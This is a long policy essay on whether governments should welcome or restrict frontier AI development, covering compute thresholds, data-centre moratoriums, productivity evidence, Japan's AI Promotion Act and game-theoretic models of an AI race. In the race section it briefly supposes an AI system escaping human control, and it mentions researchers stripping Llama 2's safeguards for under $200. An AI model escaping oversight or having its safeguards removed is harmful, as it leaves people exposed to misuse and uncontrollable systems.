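# Whether Governments Should Welcome or Restrict the Development of Frontier AI

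## What a government decides when it welcomes or restricts frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Each model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust over weeks or months until the model can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A few companies do this work, mostly in the United States, as Chee, Koh and Lee noted in *Global tug of war over AI rules* (2026). Since the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, much of the public argument has been about how to regulate these companies: which tests to require, and what should happen when a model fails them.

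A government first has to decide whether it wants frontier AI developed within its borders at all. Development here means the research and training that produce new models, as distinct from running or using existing ones. A country's enthusiasm for using AI does not settle this question.

### Who builds frontier models, and what it takes

Frontier models are the most capable ones at a given time, so the list changes every few months. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, listed seven in May 2026, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China. Several of these companies have released stronger models since.

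Lawmakers need a firmer definition than a rank, and most have settled on compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models above 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Sexton reports that by June 2025 at least 30 models had passed the European threshold but only a handful had passed the American one, so a model can count as frontier under EU law but not under New York's. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the rules count operations instead of measuring abilities because governments often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it.

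Frontier AI developers differ greatly in size. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of the five largest at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges are wide, especially for DeepMind, because Google does not publish how it divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses. All five developers are American. China also builds frontier models, but with far less hardware in any one place. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

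The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 5×10²⁶ operations (FLOP). The leading companies disclose little, and newer runs are probably larger. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) calculates the cost of a run by dividing its total operations by the number one chip performs in an hour at realistic efficiency, then multiplying by the rental price of a chip-hour. An H100-class chip peaks at 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second. At 35% of that peak, the top of the range the paper assumes for the main phase of training, Grok 4 would take about 400 million chip-hours, or five and a half months on 100,000 chips. At $1.50 per chip-hour, the lowest price the paper considers, the run would cost about $600 million. Less favourable assumptions raise the cost well above $1 billion.

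*The price of the frontier*, Poleg's tracker built on Epoch AI's data, puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The largest run draws over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*.

However, the run that produces a named model is only the last step in developing it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, only a tenth of which went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent about 23% and 12% of their research computing on final runs. Three companies are a small sample, but they suggest that a legal threshold that counts only the final run misses most of the work of development. They also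 suggest that a follower who learns which experiments succeeded can skip much of the leader's expense.

A company that wants to stay at the frontier must therefore keep enlarging its fleet of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown three and a half times a year. OpenAI's computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, enough power for about 1.5 million American homes, and the company has committed some $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, as Tully reported from the company's stock-market prospectus in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). It has also signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion and cannot cancel 70% of that amount.

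Staff are harder to count than chips, and cost estimates for single runs exclude salaries. Meta's experience shows why staff matter. At the end of 2025, Meta owned more AI computing power than OpenAI rented, though perhaps half of Meta's ran its feeds and advertising, and it was still trying to catch up in frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, tried to recruit top researchers with enormous pay offers.

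### Four things a state can admit or refuse

Chee and colleagues summarise the EU's AI Act as governing the "development, deployment, distribution and use" of AI systems. A slightly different division works better for the first choice because it includes physical infrastructure. A state can allow or refuse the training of new models, the construction of data centres, the offering of models to the public, and their use. Governments control each of these with different policy tools, and often through different officials.

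**Training.** Governments can control training directly, by requiring a licence or, more mildly, notification before a large run starts. They can also control it indirectly, through the supply of chips. Belfield proposes combining the two by letting only developers who accept oversight accumulate the chips that a frontier run requires. Chips suit this purpose because so few firms make them. Many steps in the supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A country that makes the chips, or the machines that make them, can also use export controls to limit training abroad. Belfield acknowledges that controlling chips would be much less effective if progress stopped depending on ever more compute, or if developers learned to spread a run over many small sites.

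**Data centres.** Governments can encourage or limit data centres through planning permission, grid connections, water rights and tax. On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order halting new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water and air (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed a statewide halt earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it. By December, a New York bill with stringent rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

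Even when a national government welcomes AI development, local governments can often block the data centres it depends on. Aton found in *Coming to a county near you* (2026) that by August 2026 most American states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centre construction. In November, the council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to keep refusing rezoning and building applications for data centres until the end of June 2027, Greenwood reported in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

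Approving or refusing data centres is also an imprecise way to control frontier AI development. OpenAI divided its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its users, and the five largest laboratories probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power between them. A government that refuses a data centre therefore refuses capacity for chatbots and video recommendations as well as for training. Nor does approving a data centre give a country its own AI laboratory. In Epoch AI's list of large sites, the owner and the user are often different companies. The Emirati firm G42 owns Stargate UAE, which OpenAI is to use, and Nscale owns the chips that Microsoft uses at Sines in Portugal. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

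**Offering models to the public.** A government can restrict access to its market, even for companies that have no office in the country. Italy's data protection authority did this in 2023 when it blocked ChatGPT. A government can also make release depend on the results of safety tests. It has less control over open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained parameters. Anyone with enough compute can run these models, and blocking a website doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

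The quickest way for a government to influence how AI is used is through its own purchasing, because it is a large buyer. It can also pay firms to adopt AI or forbid particular acts. The American Take It Down Act, for example, makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent, including AI-generated fakes, but does not restrict the tools used to make them.

### From welcome to prohibition

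A state's position on each of these activities falls on a scale. *Welcoming* means permitting the activity and helping it with law, money, electricity, land or public contracts. *Merely permitting* means applying the ordinary law on companies, planning and consumers, without special help or obstacles. *Restricting* means using law or state power to limit or delay the activity, and *prohibition* is its most extreme form.

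| | Welcoming | Merely permitting | Restricting | Prohibiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Research grants, public chips for developers | Ordinary company law | A licence or a cap on the size of runs | No runs above a set size |
| Building data centres | Fast permits, reserved grid capacity, tax relief | The usual planning queue | New York's pause above 50 megawatts | No permits, with no end date |
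| Offering models | Help for new products to reach the market | Ordinary consumer law | Release only after tests | A block on the service |
| Using models | Adoption targets, public purchasing | No special rule | Limits in schools or courts | A general ban on use |

Restrictive positions include moratoriums and pacing. A *moratorium* is a legal halt for a set period or until a condition is met. *Pacing* limits how fast models' abilities advance without halting progress. Headlines blur these differences. Hale's *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers* (2026) uses the word "ban" for a measure that lasts one year.

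*Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (Fuelle and Lang, 2025) describes a general move towards welcoming AI in the first half of 2025. The Trump administration ordered cuts in the regulatory burden on developing and adopting AI, the EU looked for ways to simplify its AI Act, and more countries funded research and secure data centres or drew up national mandates for adoption. This account does not clearly separate developing AI from adopting it. A target for civil servants to use AI and a subsidy for a company that trains it both count as "pro-innovation", though a country could easily have either without the other.

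The first choice, whether to allow frontier AI development at all, logically precedes regulation. Rules for training a model safely matter only where someone is allowed to train one, just as a country that has ruled out nuclear reactors needs no code for operating them. Ministers may still sensibly ask what inspectors could achieve before deciding whether to allow development, and a convincing answer would be a reason to allow it. But even the best available licence may still be too weak, so a government that has designed one must still decide whether a licensed laboratory is better than none.

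### The state's own part in creating the industry

In *How the State Built This AI Moment* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tess Doezema and Nina Frahm argue that governments fostered the AI that they now complain is out of their control, so they are not judging something that came from outside. They reject what the social scientist Sheila Jasanoff calls the law-lag narrative, in which the law fails to keep up with technology. From 2017 on, states published strategies to move AI out of the laboratory and into the economy. Canada and France had national programmes, and Britain offered tax breaks. In May 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $140 million for seven AI research institutes, with Google, Amazon and Intel among its partners. Doezema and Frahm read even the draft of the EU's AI Act as encouragement, since its stated aim was to give people the confidence to adopt AI.

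Their evidence shows that states encouraged the industry, but it does not fully support their claim that ChatGPT is the "offspring" of policymakers' breeding. The American grant is small compared with the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024, and tiny compared with worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, which is approaching $1 trillion a year. Public money probably mattered more earlier, when it paid for basic research and the internet, than when companies were scaling up the models.

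The objection still changes how to read the scale. If a state has spent years providing grants and tax relief, moving to "merely permitting" would reduce its support, and developers will experience that as a loss. Ending a subsidy is not a restriction, though the two are easy to confuse in a budget debate. A government that does nothing new is not neutral either, because its existing support continues. Governments still face the first choice, however. Doezema and Frahm themselves want the public to debate whether AI should be "unleashed to transform societies and economies" at all, and they object to the law-lag story because it prevents that debate.

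### A country that is neither for nor against

Imagine a country of eight million people with an overloaded electricity grid. Its health service buys AI assistants for every clinic, and small firms get tax relief when they adopt them. Its parliament has banned new data centres above 50 megawatts. No company develops frontier models there, though no law forbids it.

A minister could call this country pro-AI because of the clinics, and a campaigner could call it anti-AI because of the planning law. It welcomes the use of AI, merely permits foreign companies to offer their models, and prohibits large data centres. It also permits training, but a single frontier run draws more than 100 megawatts, so the planning law rules out any new site that could hold one. A laboratory could still open an office in the capital, hire the country's best researchers and rent its chips abroad, as OpenAI and Anthropic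 already rent theirs. Parliament's vote on electricity therefore kept the chips for frontier training out of the country while still allowing the people who decide how to use them to work there.

The country also helps to pay for development elsewhere. Its clinics buy subscriptions from foreign companies, which spend part of the revenue on training their next models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute. The country meanwhile relies on models that foreign companies build and could withdraw.

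One country might buy AI for its hospitals but use planning law to keep data centres off its grid, while its neighbour leases land and power to a foreign laboratory's data centre but keeps AI out of its schools and ministries. A ranking of countries by their friendliness to AI might place both in the middle, despite their opposite policies. A laboratory also couldn't tell from either country's record whether it could move its researchers there. The first country's government, for example, has never had to decide whether it wants people to develop the next generation of models under its laws.

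## The case for welcoming development

The argument that a government should want frontier development under its own laws has four premises, though its supporters seldom spell them all out:

1. Frontier AI brings large benefits.
2. A country that hosts development captures more of these benefits than one that only buys the product.
3. Restriction forgoes benefits that nobody can recover later.
4. Governments can handle the harms while development goes on.

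A government can accept some of these arguments and reject others. If it believes in the benefits of AI but doubts that countries that host AI developers get more of them, it has good reason to buy AI but little reason to attract the companies that make it.

*A Playbook for AI Policy* (Whitaker, 2024), written for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, urges the United States to deregulate energy production and data-centre construction, compete for the best researchers and protect its laboratories from spies. Some of Whitaker's reasons concern rivalry with other states, but the economic argument would apply even to a country with no rivals.

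### Large promises and small figures

Whitaker compares AI taking over mental work to the flour mill taking over the physical work of grinding. A mill can only grind, but people can use the same general-purpose model on a contract, a computer program or a chemistry problem, so one better model can help many industries at once. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, identifies possible breakthroughs in fields from agriculture and clean technology to medicine and transport.

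Some of AI's best-known results in science and medicine came from systems more specialised than frontier models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers at Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial published in 2025, patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, on average, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial had only 71 patients. Whitaker calls such systems narrow AI and would leave most of them unregulated. A country could forbid frontier training runs and still have AlphaFold and rentosertib, so neither is good evidence for welcoming frontier development.

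General-purpose models have also produced useful results. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which its Gemini models propose computer programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models try to improve the best ones. One of the resulting programs schedules work in Google's data centres and frees about 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Even MacCarthy and Klaus, who criticise the race for better models, wrote in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (November 2026) that existing models were capable enough for almost all normal business uses.

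So far, national statistics show only small gains. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) examines why British output per worker has picked up since early 2024. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the Bank's findings on AI. Firms in the Bank's regular survey estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, which the Bank converts into 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. In Heaton's illustration, a team that used to handle 200 jobs a month now handles one more because of AI. The Bank attributes most of the pickup to firms hiring fewer people. Productivity in information and communication, one of the sectors most exposed to AI, has improved but remains no higher than its pre-Covid average.

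American productivity growth has also been modest. Frey (2026) notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder, rose only 0.2% over the year. Output per hour grew by about 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and Frey doubts that AI will match that.

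Managers who estimate what AI did for their firm are partly guessing, because they don't know how the firm would have done without it. A survey of firms would also miss most of the value of a new drug. The same British firms expect AI to speed up productivity growth by about 0.9 points a year over the next three years, roughly six times the current rate. They may be wrong, as buyers of new technology often are. The evidence so far supports a modest benefit now, but it doesn't settle whether a large one will follow.

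MacCarthy and Klaus use the weak figures to argue against further development. They argue that if today's models are good enough, the remaining work is to fit them into businesses, which they expect to take decades, and that training another expensive model does little to help. They note that spending on Fable 5, Anthropic's largest and priciest model when they wrote, had levelled off at about 11% of the revenue from the company's tools. Their argument is fair for invoices and customer service but weaker for research, where a more capable model might solve problems that current ones can't. Customers can also choose cheaper models partly because those models now do what only frontier models could do a year or two earlier. If development stopped, the cheaper models would eventually stop improving too.

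### What a host country keeps

The most reliable local gain from a laboratory comes from its staff, who pay income tax and spend their wages where they live. Some leave to found companies nearby, and recruiting is easier for the next laboratory in the same city. Economists call such a concentration of firms and skills a cluster.

*Counterpoint*, a 2018 article in *Communications of the ACM*, credits much of America's success in computing to the permissive policy that the federal government adopted in the 1990s, and blames more cautious rules, particularly in Europe, for driving talent away. It predicts that engineers and companies will keep moving to the countries that treat them best. The history is consistent with this argument, but the United States also had a huge single market and far more venture capital, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from policy.

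Recent British figures give more direct support. The Bank of England estimates that new AI activity accounts for just under a fifth of the country's economic growth since the start of 2026. Heaton reports that the Bank attributes this to companies developing and installing AI, with little sign yet of broader gains among users. For now, Britain seems to earn more from supplying AI than from using it. But the Bank's category is broad and presumably includes consultants who install an American chatbot at an insurance company as well as Google DeepMind's researchers in London. The consultants would have work even if Britain had no AI laboratory. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026) reports that Bailey named business services as one area where AI investment is supporting activity but did not say by how much.

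Data centres bring construction work to places with or without an AI laboratory. In 2025 they made up nearly 46% of private office construction in the United States, about $41.2 billion, up from less than 5% a decade earlier, according to trade association figures cited in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). Most of those jobs end when the site opens, and a finished data centre employs few people for its size. It does pay local taxes, unless the government waived them to attract it.

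Tax on profits is less certain. A laboratory that spends most of its revenue on chips and research has little profit to tax, and a multinational can often report its profits in another country.

Hosting also gives a government legal power over the company that a foreign customer lacks, including the power to demand information and, in an emergency, to stop a release. Early access to new models depends less on hosting. Britain's AI Safety Institute was able to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release in 2024 because of its expertise and its agreements with the companies, although both are American.

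Most of the value of AI probably spreads beyond the country that hosts the developer. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that most of the rest had gone to consumers. If AI follows that pattern, a hospital in a country with no AI laboratory gains about as much from a better diagnostic model as one next door to the developer. Software firms can also earn money from AI wherever they have access to a model. Hong reports a forecast by the research and advisory firm Gartner that revenue from AI software, services and consumer products will reach $4.4 trillion by 2030. Gartner expects no more than 30% of that revenue to count towards paying for the chips and data centres.

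Even a small share of the wealth from frontier AI could transform a small country. But only a few companies train frontier models, and many governments would like to host those companies. If governments bid against each other with tax relief and cheap electricity, the winner may give up much of what it hoped to gain.

### Whether the investment will pay

The local gains also depend on the industry's finances. Gartner (2026) estimated in October that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Hong reports that Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion. Gartner also warned that owners might have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of their spending by the end of 2030, and it does not expect them to earn the 12% return before the end of 2032.

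The gap does not mean investors will lose $4.9 trillion, because part of the $8.5 trillion is the profit they hope for and a data centre that opens in 2029 will keep earning after 2030. But accepting a lower return would not close the gap. Gartner forecasts capital spending of $7.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030, about twice the revenue it expects the data centres to earn.

Investors were already worried before the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026. On October 30 the Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, fell by more than 3.5%, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). In the elections, voters backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to curb data centres. Shares rose the next day, but by midday on November 5 the Nasdaq was down 5.2%, a loss of more than $3 trillion in market value, according to Oreskovic's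 *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026).

The fall shows part of the cost of restriction if investors sold because voters had turned against data centres. If they sold because companies had planned too many data centres, restriction might even save the industry money. President Trump blamed the fall on the Democrats' victory. MacCarthy and Klaus blame overinvestment, citing Gartner's estimate and the 17% fall in October in the shares of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips.

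Both explanations are probably partly right. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) describes investors worrying about construction delays and returns on AI spending. The falls in October can't have been a reaction to the election results, but the election did change companies' plans. Oreskovic reports that Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said building in the United States would be harder and that every large data-centre operator was now considering sites abroad. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk around 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028.

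In late November the Nasdaq and S&P 500 were heading for their worst November since 2008, according to The Korea Times' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). A rebound left the Nasdaq down 3.8% for the month, according to The Bull's *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December* (2026). AI shares fell again on December 4, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own fourth-quarter revenue targets. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes wider doubts about whether AI can produce enough profit and productivity to justify the investment.

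A technology can be useful and still ruin its investors. Telephone and internet companies laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, and many went bankrupt, but the cable later gave internet users cheap capacity. A similar crash in AI would do the most harm to host countries, through failed companies, unfinished sites and lost tax. Countries that only buy AI might get cheap computing, but they would still face some disruption. Gartner warns AI customers to prepare for fewer suppliers, unstable prices and discontinued models. A government that offers land to a company leaving Texas should therefore ask who will pay for the grid connection if the company fails.

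### What waiting costs

Even a temporary restriction can have a permanent cost. Suppose AI would raise a country's output by 9% over ten years, which is what British firms' forecast of 0.9 points a year would add up to if it held for a decade. A restriction then delays the whole process by two years. Output eventually reaches the same level as it would have without the delay, but the country never gets back the income it missed on the way. Ignoring interest and other growth, the loss is roughly

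loss = length of the delay × eventual gain in output

or 2 × 9% = 18% of one year's output. At the current British rate of about 0.15 points a year, the gain after ten years would be 1.5%, and the same delay would cost 3% of a year's output. The cost of waiting thus depends heavily on whether the large benefits arrive.

*Counterpoint* argues that delaying new technology can lead to deaths. It estimates that the US Food and Drug Administration's slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for stomach ulcers, led to up to 15,000 deaths in the 1980s. It also cites a model from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars leads to 15,500 additional road deaths and a 25% delay leads to 112,400. Officials tend to overlook such deaths because nobody can identify the people an earlier approval would have saved, while everyone can see the victims of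 a dangerous product.

Nobody can identify the people whom caution saves, either. The same agency held up approval of thalidomide in the early 1960s, while the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. The estimate for driverless cars also assumes that the cars would be much safer than human drivers, which regulators can't know before testing them.

These examples concern finished products, whereas a new AI model is many more steps away from helping a patient. Researchers may use the model to find a promising molecule, but chemists still have to make it and doctors have to test it for years. Delaying the model by a year delays the treatment by a year only if nothing else was holding it up.

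The harm from restricting development also depends on which country does it. If the country of eight million described earlier turns away a laboratory, the laboratory trains its model elsewhere and the country's clinics can still buy it. The country loses the jobs and the tax but hardly any of the medical benefit. If the United States halted large training runs, progress could slow for everyone, which would harm patients abroad as well. The argument that delay leads to deaths is therefore much stronger against restriction in countries whose companies can train frontier models than anywhere else.

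Smaller countries have a different reason to hurry, because an industry cluster that forms elsewhere may be hard to attract later. But latecomers can avoid much of what the leaders spent.

### Dealing with harm as it appears

*Counterpoint* proposes to deal with harm through what it calls *permissionless innovation*, which lets people develop and sell new technology without asking first and has the state step in after something goes wrong. The article contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which governments set limits or bans in advance when they judge the risks too great.

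The doctrine still leaves room for law. People injured by a faulty product can sue, and consumer agencies can punish deception. Insurers charge careless companies more, and the threat of these costs gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Where existing law fails, *Counterpoint* accepts narrow new rules that pass a cost-benefit test. Regulators then respond to problems that have occurred, without blocking useful products over problems that never arise.

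This works well when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy. The customer notices and complains, and the company can pay compensation and fix the fault. It works less well if victims can't tell what harmed them, or if the damage exceeds what the company could pay. If the harm is irreversible, a court will act too late. Bommasani and colleagues warn that without safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases "potentially irreversible harms", though they note that experts disagree about how likely this is. They add that early design choices can shape a technology for decades, so mistakes may be harder to correct later than the doctrine implies.

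*Counterpoint* itself concedes that "killer robots" and other existential threats may need control. This was a small concession in 2018, because the paper considered powerful general-purpose AI to be far off. It mostly discussed narrow systems such as driverless cars, which already had a specialised regulator. A frontier model has no single use, so it has no obvious regulator.

Whitaker also wants frontier development to continue but argues that the strongest models need different treatment, because even developers don't know exactly what a new model can do until they have trained and tested it. Researchers removed the safeguards from Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, for less than $200. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, suing the developer doesn't remove the copies.

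Whitaker would therefore leave most AI alone, oversee the training of only the strongest models, test them for dangerous uses and require companies to report incidents. This version of the premise about harms is more defensible, but it changes the conclusion. A government that accepts it can still welcome development but needs to have inspectors in place before the next model is ready.

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

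Japan has passed a law to encourage AI development. Its parliament approved the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technology on May 28, 2025, and it took full effect that September. The government was worried that Japan had fallen behind other rich countries in both AI investment and AI use.

Most of the Act's duties fall on the state. The government must adopt a national plan for AI, support research, give researchers access to shared computers and data, and train specialists. A new headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of all ministers, coordinates the work. Companies that use AI must try to use it actively to improve their business and must cooperate with government measures. When AI harms people's rights, the state is to study the case and give the companies guidance.

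The Act does not require developers to obtain a licence for training or run safety tests, and it sets no compute threshold. It bans no use of AI, creates no fines and has no separate rules for frontier models. Japan instead relies on existing laws, including criminal, privacy and copyright law, to deal with those who cause harm. Its copyright law was already generous to developers, generally letting them copy works for data analysis. Japan's approach is therefore close to permissionless innovation, combined with substantial public funding.

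Japan's cabinet adopted its first national AI plan in December 2025, aiming to make the country the easiest in the world to develop and use AI in. The government also planned to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on Japanese foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other AI products run.

An early test of the approach to harm came in January 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, created sexualised images of real people. The government asked X to make improvements, and the responsible minister said legal measures were possible if it did not. The Act let officials investigate and advise, but they would have needed another law to punish the company.

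Japan has not yet gained a frontier developer under the law. Sexton's list of frontier models in May 2026 included none from Japan. Anthropic opened an office in Tokyo in the autumn of 2025, but OpenAI had done so in 2024, before the Act existed, and neither company moved its main research there. Eight months was too short to build a laboratory, so the list is weak evidence against the policy. It does suggest that permissive law alone attracts little frontier research when the chips, the money and most of the experienced researchers are in another country.

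## The argument that rivals will build it anyway

Some governments want frontier AI mainly because they expect a rival to build it if they don't. Suppose the United States stops developing it and China carries on. If frontier AI is dangerous, Americans remain exposed, because a system that escapes human control, or helps someone make a pathogen, can do harm across borders. They will also have given up the benefits of developing it and their influence over how others do so. According to this argument, the US government should therefore not stop. Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States.

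The argument applies mainly to builder countries, those with companies able to train frontier models, because other countries have no lead to lose. It depends on whether the rival would and could keep developing frontier AI if the country restricted its own companies, and on how much of the danger comes from the country's own laboratories.

### The race as a two-country game

Suppose each government can either *race*, letting its companies advance as fast as they can, or *restrain* them. Score every outcome against the case in which both restrain, which counts as 0. Three quantities determine the other scores:

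- *G* is what a country gains by racing alone and getting ahead.
- *L* is what the other country loses by falling behind.
- *r* is the expected harm to each country from every country that races, through accidents, misuse or loss of control.

If both race, neither gets ahead and each suffers 2*r*. With *G* = 6, *L* = 6 and *r* = 2, the game looks like this, with the American score first:

| | China restrains | China races |
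|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0, 0 | −8, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, −8 | −4, −4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets −4 by racing and −8 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

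The result depends on the sizes of *G*, *L* and *r*. Against a restrained rival, a country gains *G* − *r* by racing, so it prefers restraint if *r* is larger than *G*. Against a racing rival, it gets −2*r* by racing and −(*L* + *r*) by holding back, so it prefers restraint if *r* is larger than *L*.

| | *G* | *L* | *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger | 6 | 6 | 0 | Both race, and neither is worse off than if both had restrained |
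| Moderate danger | 6 | 6 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Moderate danger, small prize | 1 | 6 | 2 | Each restrains if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't |
| Great danger | 6 | 6 | 7 | Each restrains, whatever the other does |

An agreement can have the same effect as a smaller prize. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheating and the penalty is 10. The expected penalty of 5 then lowers the payoff from cheating on a restrained rival from 4 to −1. This is worse than keeping the agreement, so mutual restraint is stable. But with these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a government only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to comply.

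Repeating the prisoner's dilemma also makes cooperation easier to sustain. If each country can see what the other did last year and will race permanently once the other cheats, a country that cheats gains 4 once and then loses 4 every year. Cheating is then worthwhile only to a government that values each year less than half as much as the year before. But if one year of cheating could win a permanent lead, the threat of later retaliation no longer deters it.

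### Racing and caution

A laboratory in a race also chooses how much testing to skip. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a randomly drawn capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

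Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. The follower can win by cutting its safety level to just below *s* − Δ, which would give it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore holds back as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader chooses

*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader's AI has a 20% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead gives a 50% chance. At that level of enmity, a lead of 0.4 would make the AI completely safe.

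In the model, extra teams and extra enmity can both increase the danger. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases it. Suppose two complete enemies have capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. If each knows both capabilities, the average risk rises to about 67%, because teams that discover they are nearly equal abandon most of their caution.

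These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and every increase in safety slows a team down. The model also assumes that teams can't make agreements, so it gives no evidence about whether agreements would work. It does give a reason to be careful with intelligence reports and public rankings that reveal how close a rival is without slowing either side.

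### The Trump administration's reasons

In September 2026, after the heads of several leading American laboratories called for a slowdown, President Trump refused. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he told journalists in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China, adding, "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen", and said that winning would help deal with the risks.

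In terms of the game, Trump was claiming that *G* and *L* are large and *r* is close to zero. If he is right about the danger, there is no dilemma and no need for a treaty. He also assumes that the race has a finishing line. If AI instead brings a series of advances that competitors copy within months, being first is worth much less.

Other officials and allies gave different reasons. Vice President Vance found it odd that leading companies were begging to be regulated, and he compared their request to a Trojan horse, according to *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view, cited in Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), is that laboratories should answer for what they create but America must stay ahead. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

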